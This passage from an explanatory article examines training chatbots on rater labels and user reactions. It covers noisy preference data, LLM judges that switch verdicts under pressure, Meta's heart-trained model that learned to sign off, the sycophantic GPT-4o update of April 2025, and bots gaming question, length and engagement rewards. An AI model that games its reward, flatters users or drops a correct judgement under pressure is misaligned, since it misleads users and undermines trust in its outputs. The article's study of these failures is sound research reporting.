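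The procedure is somewhat circular, because it uses models to judge the human labels that are supposed to teach models what people want. The eight reward models were trained on other preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, where an AI supplied the labels. If they all favour longer answers, they will outvote a rater who rightly chose a short one, and an LLM judge with the same bias will score the cleaning as a success. The relabelled pairs are some evidence against such a shared bias, because the new annotators mostly agreed with the models when all eight contradicted a label, but there were only 40 such pairs. Yeh and colleagues also suggest sending labels that the models contradict back to a human for a second look.

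The effect of cleaning the data depends heavily on the method. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) benchmarked 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained models on the cleaned data and scored the models' answers with a separate reward model. On HelpSteer2, eight of the methods lowered the score.

Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. The most reliable method removed every pair on which a majority of six reward models contradicted the label. On a safety dataset, this raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while flipping the same pairs cut it to 3.2. When Yeh and Li read some of the suspect pairs in HelpSteer2, they often found greetings or vague questions for which neither answer could be much good, so flipping the label wouldn't help. But on Anthropic's data, flipping did better than removal when all six models contradicted the label,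 which fits the finding that most such labels were mistakes.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody has a set of verified labels to compare against, so they can measure whether the trained model improves, but not how many correct labels a method throws away.

### Keeping the disagreement

Mistakes by the original rater caused only 2% of the disagreements between annotators in the table above, which is a reason to record disagreement instead of correcting it. An ordinary reward model can't record it, because it gives each answer a single score. An answer that everyone rates 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half of people rate 1 and the other half rate 5.

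A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores instead. It might give a probability for each rating from 1 to 5, or a mean μ and a spread s. If people's scores follow a bell curve and vary independently for the two answers, the chance of preferring A to B becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has an S shape like σ. In the example, both answers have a mean of 3, but the spread is 0 for the first, uncontroversial answer and 2 for the second, divisive one. A developer could subtract half the spread from the mean, which would lower the divisive answer to 2 and leave the uncontroversial one at 3. Before giving a divisive answer, the chatbot could instead ask a question, such as whether the user wants the chemistry of the wine stain explained.

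The main obstacle is that most datasets don't have ratings or strengths of preference from several people for each pair. Without these, a developer can't tell whether a 73% vote for A reflects a mean gap of 0.6 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 1.2 with a spread of 2. Careless clicking also widens the spread, just as differences in taste do. The developer still has to decide how to use the spread. Subtracting it from the mean score favours answers that nobody dislikes, much as the Borda rule does.

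### Replacing the raters with LLM judges

An LLM judge costs far less than a person and doesn't tire, so a developer might prefer to drop human labels. Wu tested whether LLM judges keep their choices more consistently than people do, using swapped choices similar to those in the human experiment.

Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs from Anthropic's data and gave reasons. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer, and asked it to explain what made that answer stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. People had failed to report 91% of their swaps, but the comparison favors the models because they could still see their own choice and reasons. When Wu had the models first give only a letter, acceptance rose significantly in four of them. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5%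 to 52%.

In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. The median switch rate was 91% across 13 models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. Models that had corrected a false statement about their choice gave up the same choice under mild pressure.

An ordinary labelling pipeline uses a judge's first verdict without challenging it, so these rates don't measure how often its labels are wrong. They matter more when a judge discusses its verdict with a user or another model. The fifteen models are also weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. A developer can find out whether a judge's first verdict is right only by comparing it with the judgements of qualified people.

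In their data-cleaning benchmark, Yeh and Li used GPT-4o alone to find wrong labels. Removing the pairs whose labels GPT-4o disagreed with raised the average score on three datasets but lowered it on HelpSteer2, from 6.5 to 5.7. When both answers gave harmful advice, GPT-4o still had to choose one, so about half of these pairs stayed in the data. A committee of reward models split its votes on these pairs and removed more of them.

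### When there is no true label

The modified losses, rater weighting and data cleaning all assume that each pair has a true label hidden by errors. Suppose instead that, in the wine stain example, 73% of people always want the short answer and 27% always want the chemistry explained. A developer who treats the minority's labels as errors would set e to 0.27. The robust loss then corrects the share who prefer the short answer to (0.73 − 0.27) / (1 − 2 × 0.27), or 100%. Training widens the score gap without limit, and the model learns to give everyone the short answer.

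Dawid and Skene's method can even count a rater's vote as evidence for the answer the rater rejected. If the same difference in taste affects most of the pairs, the minority raters will disagree with the majority most of the time, and the method will estimate their accuracy at below 50% and reverse their votes. Huang and colleagues say that their estimated preference isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but they still train on one winner for each pair or discard the pair. For the wine stain, either choice leaves out the people who wanted the chemistry.

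## Do the reactions of ordinary users give a better signal?

The person who writes a prompt knows what they want and often finds out within minutes whether the answer worked, while a paid rater has to guess what they wanted. Users also bring vast numbers of real tasks, and developers don't have to pay them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should train on users' reactions because expert annotators often have different goals and values from the people who use the product. Their team at Meta tried this with the company's chatbot, Meta AI.

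### Who reacts, and to what

Most answers get no reaction. Meta AI users can press on a message to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one. The hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns little about what people want when they ask for help with a spreadsheet.

Silence is also hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may do nothing, and that some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction. If only satisfied users give a thumbs-up, then:

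chance of a thumbs-up = chance that the user is satisfied × chance that a satisfied user reacts

Suppose a chatbot's clarifying questions and its final answers each satisfy 80% of users. Satisfied users react to 0.1% of the questions and 1% of the answers, so the thumbs-up rates are 0.08% and 0.8%. A reward model that predicts thumbs-ups would put the final answer about 2.3 points ahead. In a Bradley–Terry model, that gap means a 91% preference, although users were equally happy with both. (These numbers are illustrative.)

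Another Meta team had this problem with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. Models trained on these reactions favoured long answers over questions. The share of positive reactions also varied with the type of conversation, for example between romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model could predict reactions from the type alone, whatever the quality of the reply.

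Some researchers hope to learn from the majority of users, who give no explicit feedback, by observing their behavior. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers reading chatbot answers and tracked their gaze through webcams. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55%, which is close to guessing, to 64%. However, the participants were paid, and ordinary users may not want a chatbot to track their eyes.

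### BlenderBot 3x and the hostile users

Meta had already tested learning from the public on an older chatbot, BlenderBot 3, which it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed about 228,000 of its conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) and used them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and 31% did so at least once, producing 94,428 reactions across 2.8 million chatbot messages.

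About 30% of users were hostile, meaning they sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something offensive. The researchers identified these users' conversations as those in which a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages, a cut-off they call fairly arbitrary.

To find out what the reactions were worth, the team had three paid raters judge samples of the chatbot's messages and took the majority verdict:

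| User's reaction | Messages that paid raters judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 90% |
| No reaction | 83% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 46% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38% |

A thumbs-up added little information because most messages were good anyway. A thumbs-down was more informative, although paid raters found nothing wrong with about half of the messages users marked as nonsensical or inappropriate. Reactions in hostile conversations followed a broadly similar pattern, which suggests that many hostile users still voted sincerely.

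The researchers then tried to remove unreliable users. They trained a model on part of the reactions and used it to predict the rest, repeating this with different parts until every reaction had a prediction. If too many of a user's reactions disagreed with the predictions, they dropped all of that user's reactions. This raised the reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid raters, about a quarter of the number of user reactions, gave 88.8%, and combining the two gave 89.2%.

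This comparison favours the paid raters because the test counted a prediction as correct if it matched other paid raters' labels. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the filter also can't distinguish a troll from a sincere user with unusual tastes.

Still, the finished model, BlenderBot 3x, was better than BlenderBot 3. Paid raters judged 94.4% of its responses good, up from 85.3%, and users gave a thumbs-up to 3.5% of its messages, up from 2.1%. The reward model used to train it had learned from paid labels and safety data as well as users' reactions. In trials on a smaller version, training directly on the reactions barely helped. It worked much better to train a reward model on the reactions and use it to label all the chatbot's past messages, including those without reactions. This came close to the result with paid labels, at least by the researchers' automatic score.

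### Hearts and goodbyes

Hostile users are at least a recognizable problem. It is harder to correct for sincere users who reward whatever pleases them at once.

Han and colleagues had good reasons to choose hearts as their signal. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI a week or two later, although this may only mean that enthusiastic people do both. The team trained a reward model on a million messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts.

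They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but a different weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
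| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the model wished them well and signed off. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

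Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that it came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that achieved it lost 16% of its helpfulness score. The milder version's result is easier to defend. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, which users seldom like, and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Its 0.95 correlation means that it predicted hearts well, so it would also have given high scores to a model that charmed users with false answers.

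Nie and colleagues found the same tendency in thumbs-ups, which users often gave at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common. They concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward, but kept two of them to help select training examples. One predicts a thumbs-up, and the other predicts whether the user will continue the conversation. The chat model writes several replies to a message, and the team uses these predictions to help rank them. A biased score can do less damage there because it only affects the choice among replies that the model already writes, and the model isn't trained to maximize the score.

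### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' reactions to its reward in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

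Within days, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

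A new signal can do this without anyone altering the old one. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. (The scores here are invented, since OpenAI has published none.) The primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.8:

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

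The primary signal scores the frank answer higher by the same margin in every row, but training reinforces flattery once the weight on thumbs ratings passes 0.67.

It isn't certain that the thumbs signal was the main cause. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually. It called its diagnosis an early assessment. Finding out would require an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept everything else, and neither account reports one.

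#### What the checks showed

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who chatted with the model to judge how it came across, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

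OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched the model, which it later called "the wrong call". The A/B tests couldn't have provided an independent check, because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and product usage, all of which would favor a flattering model for the same reason the training signal did. Only the testers made judgements that didn't depend on whether an answer had pleased them personally.

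A New York Times investigation in November 2025, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, described the decision more harshly. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes it as reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. A reprint, The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), adds that the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails came before the April update, so the thumbs signal it added can't explain them.

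#### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to expert testers
- let volunteers try some updates early
- announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

The next major model did better on the new tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 release of GPT-5, quotes the company's sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. It also quotes early tests on live traffic, in which sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The commentary accepts this as a large improvement, but warns that training against obvious flattery could eventually produce flattery that users don't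 notice. A test built from known examples would also miss this subtler flattery.

Later in 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts about conversations with people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the resulting update cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI also created a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. In both cases, the company defined the standard with expert help instead of inferring it from what users liked.

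Its first account had proposed a different remedy, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with the goodbye problem, since a chatbot that keeps ending conversations should lose users, but it may not help with flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people exposed to sycophantic AI became less willing to say they should apologize or change their behaviour. They were also more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. If they do, a measure of long-term use would also favour the sycophantic model.

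### Complaints inside the conversation

Users often explain what went wrong, which gives developers more information than a thumbs-down. They write "No, I said Tuesday", or ask the same question again in plainer words. Such messages are common and free, and developers can use them to see what to fix. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn much from them.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of conversations. In LMSYS, people were mostly testing chatbots, while in WildChat they were using one for everyday tasks. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that over half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

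Praise is a risky training signal, because a developer who rewards every praised answer would reward some that the model should not have given. In both collections, prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write replacements in two ways. In one, it saw only the user's original request. In the other, it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the replacements, and GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer and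 more complex ones. In each cell of this table, the first score is for training on replacements written without the complaint, and the second is for those written with it:

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

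Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said may follow them less closely.

Some of the noise may also come from GPT-4o-mini, which found the complaints. On the hand-labelled conversations, it detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

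#### The case for complaints

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints are useful and that the usual evaluation hides their value. They first removed complaints that wouldn't apply to other users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the second message is no reason to give everyone a vegan recipe. Their filter kept only 48% of the complaints. Liu and colleagues had no such filter, so many of their replacement answers may have catered to wishes the original request didn't mention.

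The researchers then had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise faulty answers, with and without the complaint. They used 1,000 real cases and 2,000 artificial ones, in which they had planted an error in a good answer. One type of planted error removed a crucial detail, such as the condition in a database command that limits which accounts it deletes. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and chose the better one. The last column covers only the cases in which, according to the checker, the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other didn't:

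| Reviser and type of error | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Small model, planted | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Large model, real | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small model, real | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(For the small model on planted errors, the text of the paper gives 43% and 78%. The figures here come from its tables.)

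Even a bare "wrong", which is about as informative as a thumbs-down, led the large model to fix 3 percentage points more of the planted errors and the small model to fix 10 points more.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge fails because it misses the same problems as the reviser. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time on problems it could fix unaided, and 72% on those it could fix only with a complaint. They also found that revisions made without a complaint changed style more, which seems to sway the judge. If they are right, users supply information that the model lacks and that another model can't easily provide.

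#### How reliable is the checker?

The results on real complaints depend on the checker's verdicts. The researchers compared a sample of these verdicts with human judgements, using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints.

Raw agreement may have been much higher than the kappa of 0.24. If the human and the checker each called 80% of the answers fixed, for example, they would have agreed on 76%. On the same assumption, the margin of error for kappa is about 0.3 either way, because the sample had only 63 usable cases. The checker may therefore be better than 0.24 suggests, or no better than chance.

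Random mistakes by the checker would not by themselves explain the rise from 70% to 89%, because they tend to shrink a difference, as random label flips do. But the checker judged whether a revision had addressed the complaint, and only one of the two revisers had seen the complaint. If a user wrongly "corrected" a right answer, a revision could adopt the user's mistake and the checker might count that as a fix. Some of the 19-point gain could therefore come from revisions that followed the user's complaint without improving the answer.

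The 34% figure is even weaker evidence against the judge. The judge chose the large model's complaint-based revision in 34% of the real cases where the checker said that only this revision had fixed the problem, barely more than the 32.5% across all real cases. Either the judge ignored real fixes, or the checker was often wrong about which revisions had fixed anything, and a kappa of 0.24 can't rule out checker error. The planted errors are better evidence against the judge, because the checker was reliable on them. In 45% of those cases, the judge failed to choose the large model's only correct revision.

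Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models, though they expect their findings to carry over to training. Liu and colleagues did train on complaints, and WildBench scores fell. An LLM judge produced those scores too, so the fall might reflect the same blind spot. But the same judge favoured complaint-trained models on MT-Bench, so to explain both results, the blind spot would have to be worse on harder questions. That is plausible if judges do worst on problems they can't solve themselves.

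Programming tasks with automatic tests could help settle the dispute, because the programs can be checked without human judges. A developer could train one model on revisions made with filtered complaints and another on revisions made without them, then compare how often their programs pass. For advice or writing, people would have to compare the answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried this on a small scale and found it very difficult, because the answers were long and covered subjects their annotators didn't know.

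## What happens when a chatbot is trained on one measure of good conversation?

OpenAI's thumbs signal was one of several rewards for GPT-4o, so it is hard to tell how much of the model's flattery it caused. Earlier experiments on much smaller chatbots are easier to interpret. In 2019 and 2020, a team led by MIT researchers trained chatbots, each on a different measure of good conversation, then had people talk to each one and rate it.

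### What people notice

Some of their measures came from *What makes a good conversation?* by See, Roller and colleagues (2019), which examined how four features of a chatbot's messages affect people's opinion of it: repetition, rare words, closeness to the user's last message, and questions. The researchers built 28 versions of a small chatbot with different amounts of each. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns, as if getting to know a stranger, and rated it on eight qualities.

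Repetition did the most damage. Stopping the bot from reusing its own phrases improved its ratings on all eight qualities.

Asking more questions improved the bot's ratings up to a point. Raters found it most engaging when 65.7% of its messages contained a question, and thought it listened best at 48.9%. Humans in the training conversations asked questions in only 28.8% of their messages. Raters found a version that asked questions in 99.5% of its messages less engaging, but only 11.9% of them said it asked too many, so asking raters about question frequency alone would not have revealed most of the problem. See and colleagues warn that people may be less tolerant of excessive questions in real conversations.

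Rare words made the bot more interesting, but too many produced messages such as "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". Making replies closer to the user's last message didn't help. The researchers had judged one such setting better when they read examples, but crowdworkers rated the bot a slightly worse listener with that setting, perhaps because its replies made less sense.

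Questions and rare words therefore each work best at a moderate rate. A reward for every question keeps rising as the chatbot asks more, so training on it pushes the rate of questions towards 100%.

### Five rewards, one at a time

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, trained a chatbot on 109,000 conversations from a casual Reddit forum. They then had it talk to a fixed copy of itself, seven messages at a time, and scored its messages automatically in five ways:

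| Reward | How it was computed |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | A classifier predicts which emojis suit the message, and cheerful emojis raise the score |
| Questions | The message earns points if it has both a question word and a question mark |
| Low repetition | The message loses points for words from the bot's earlier turns, apart from very common words and question words |
| Similarity | A second model turns the bot's message and the user's into lists of numbers, and the score is how closely the two lists point in the same direction |
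| Low toxicity | The message loses points in proportion to a classifier's estimate of the chance that it is toxic |

The researchers used each reward in two kinds of training. One, word-level training, treats each word as a separate choice from a vocabulary of 20,000. If "what do you do for fun?" earns a reward, the model becomes more likely to start with "what", to follow it with "do", and so on, which makes it more likely to ask that exact question again.

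Utterance-level training uses a feature of this chatbot's design. Before writing a message, the model draws a list of 600 numbers that represents the message as a whole, and then chooses words to fit it. Calling that list the plan, the loss is:

loss = −R × (α × log P(plan) + β × log P(words given the plan))

R is the total reward from the rest of the conversation, with later rewards counting for less. α and β set how strongly training changes each step. Word-level training leaves out the first term. Including it lets training favour questions in general without favouring a particular wording. The two methods did equally well at improving sentiment and reducing toxicity, which depend mostly on word choice. Utterance-level training was better at reducing repetition, which depends on what the bot has already written.

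Crowdworkers then chatted with each bot for as long as they liked, with a minimum of three turns. They rated its quality, fluency, diversity and relevance from 1 to 7:

| Rewarded for | Total rating, word-level | Total rating, utterance-level | Chat length, word-level | Chat length, utterance-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 | 12.36 | 11.56 |
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 | 11.02 | 11.12 |
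| Low toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 | 10.74 | 11.32 |
| Low repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 | 11.52 | 10.66 |
| Questions | 9.80 | 14.14 | 12.98 | 11.68 |

(These published totals are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sums of the four published ratings, but the two question bots come first and last either way.)

The word-level question bot learned to ask a single question over and over. It earned more reward than the utterance-level version, which was trained on the same reward, but people rated it the worst of the ten bots and the utterance-level version the best. Ratings depend a lot on how thoroughly the training method exploits the reward, so one bot's rating doesn't prove that rewarding questions is either bad or safe.

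The worst bot also had the longest chats. Saleh and colleagues treat chat length as a sign of engagement, but people may answer a tedious question simply because they were asked. Among the other nine bots, chat length and ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1.

To make the reward harder to exploit, the researchers combined all five measures, with weights of 50% for low repetition, 25% for questions, 15% for sentiment and 5% each for similarity and low toxicity. A bot that repeats one question then gains on the question measure but loses on the repetition measure. In a separate round of ratings, the utterance-level bot scored 14.49, the word-level bot 13.84, and the same chatbot before any reward training 14.27. The utterance-level bot's gain of 0.22 is tiny on a scale that goes up to 28. The paper gives no margins of error, but in a similar study by several of the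 same researchers, with 40 ratings per bot, the margins were nearly two points either way.

The paper ends by suggesting "metrics tailored to a particular application domain", such as politeness for a technical-support system. It doesn't test one.

### Thirty cues and a shortage of votes

A bot that talks to itself can't learn what real users enjoy. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore trained chatbots on 14,232 exchanges between people and chatbots. They rewarded the bots for asking questions, having long conversations, and drawing laughter, cheerful messages or long answers from the user.

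One bot, trained without a KL penalty to keep it close to its original language, asked a question every turn and filled every message to the maximum length with text such as "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." Bots with the penalty became polite and cheerful. But the bot that received the most reward in its best conversations wasn't the one people rated highest, and the researchers concluded that their rewards were "not a perfect proxy for human judgments of quality".

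Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) chose their rewards more carefully in a follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. They collected about 45,000 exchanges with a varied set of chatbots, in which users could vote individual replies up or down. They calculated 30 cues for each exchange and checked which were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. The final reward used eight of them, including laughter, positive sentiment, questions and low repetition. They left out conversation length and specificity because neither was higher for upvoted replies.

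Eighty crowdworkers talked to the resulting bots and rated them on five qualities, for a maximum of 35 points:

| Bot | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Before reward training | 16.03 |
| Rewarded for low repetition | 15.48 |
| Rewarded for users' votes | 14.53 |
| Rewarded for the user's positive sentiment | 14.40 |
| Rewarded for questions | 14.05 |
| Rewarded for its own positive sentiment | 12.05 |
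| Rewarded for all eight cues, best version | 12.18 |
| Rewarded for all eight cues, same method as the single-reward bots | 11.30 |

No reward-trained bot beat the original, although the margins of error are about two points, so the best single-reward bots may be just as good. Training directly on votes didn't increase upvotes either. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to how seldom users voted, even when instructed to.

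The bot trained on the combined reward did worst. It drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the original bot, as it was trained to do, but its ratings were nearly five points lower. It also became more repetitive, even though two of its eight rewards penalized repetition. The researchers think it had too little data and settled on a narrow range of conversations that had gone well before. Training may still exploit a reward that combines several measures.

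In a second experiment, the researchers started with a better chatbot and rewarded only conversation length. The rating fell from 18.59 to 13.57.

### Why a correlation breaks down

The eight cues were associated with upvotes, yet training on them made the bots worse. One explanation is that a correlation describes only the observed range of behaviour. Suppose quality peaks when 65% of a bot's messages contain a question, and falls off evenly on either side. Among bots that ask questions in 20% to 50% of their messages, those that ask more are better, so questions predict quality. A bot trained to ask as often as possible ends up at 100%, which is as far above the peak as 30% is below it. It is therefore only as good as a bot at 30%, but gets more than three times the reward.

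A high score can also have more than one cause. People chat for longer when they are enjoying themselves, but also when the bot leaves something unresolved. If existing bots rarely leave things unresolved, most of the variation in length comes from enjoyment, and length predicts ratings well. Once a developer trains on length, training rewards the bot for either, and leaving a question unresolved is much easier than making a conversation enjoyable.

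The KL penalty helps with both problems because it keeps the bot near the behaviour for which the correlation held. With all eight cues as the reward, two bots without the penalty scored 8.70 and 9.38, and two with it scored 12.18 and 11.30. But the penalty does not improve the measure itself, and all four bots scored well below the original.

Jaques and colleagues argue that a lower rating can be acceptable if an application needs language that is appropriate, positive and polite. That is reasonable for a developer who wants politeness for its own sake, but it doesn't help one who chose politeness as a proxy for good conversation.

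### Engagement as the target

The 2020 result for conversation length didn't put companies off. For social chatbots, long conversations are often the goal.

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company turned conversation length into training labels. In the simplest version, a chatbot message is labeled engaging if the user replies and unengaging if it is the last in the conversation. A reward model learns to predict this label, and the app uses the model to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate replies (best-of-N selection). In tests on real users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who come back on a given later day, by more than 30%.

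The labels are biased because a message that settles the matter and lets the user leave counts as a failure. Meta AI's heart reactions had the opposite bias, and training on them taught the model to say goodbye. Conversation length and retention are also poor checks on each other, since both measure how much people use the app.

Meta trained the AI characters on its social apps for engagement from 2024 to 2025. Nie and colleagues measured it in two ways during week-long tests on randomly chosen users:

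- **Breadth** is the average share of periods in which a user engaged with the characters at all.
- **Depth** is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged at least once.

Measuring both breadth and depth of engagement is sensible because depth can rise when casual users leave and heavier users remain. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

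Version 12 was the exception. Meta's reward model preferred its replies over the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual 50–65%, but depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. On prompts from internal testers, the reward model preferred them only 43.7% of the time, which could have been a warning. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a sign that training has gone too far. Even a company that wants engagement for its own sake has to train on a prediction of it, and that prediction can fail in the same way as the question reward.

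Version 12 also used far more emojis. The reward model might have been scoring replies with emojis higher, so the team hid emojis from it in a separate experiment. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Correcting the reward therefore doesn't always remove an unwanted behaviour.

#### Longer isn't always better, even for engagement

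Measures of engagement can conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, and found that the people with the longest sessions had fewer of them, while those with the most sessions had short ones. Training Zo for long sessions might have driven away its most frequent users. In *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), users' ratings of another chatbot rose with the number of turns and then fell, possibly because the bot ran out of new things to talk about.

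A long conversation can also be a sign of harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in the conversation may prompt such messages. But whatever the cause, a reward model trained to predict further replies would learn to score these messages highly.

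Retention over months may have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and found that those who used social chatbots more intensively at first still did so later, which would count as success on a retention measure. But it also reports that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being.

Developers still use such measures, and not only for companions. *PaRT* (2025), a system that makes a social chatbot start conversations and change topics, increased average dialogue time from 297 to 362 seconds in a week-long test. Its developers concluded that conversations had become more in-depth, but dialogue time doesn't measure depth.

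*Sports Agent* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about sports data. After its developers improved it, the share of users who returned exactly seven days after first using it was 2.39 times as high. But the developers compared users in July with different users in October, when the sports calendar is different. In a sport with weekly fixtures, people might also return after seven days because there is another match. The number of questions a user asks is also hard to interpret, because someone might ask more when the answers are good or when the first answer didn't help.

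### Rewarding a whole conversation

Most training still scores one reply at a time, as Meta's did. This discourages a chatbot from asking a useful question, because the benefit comes only after the user answers.

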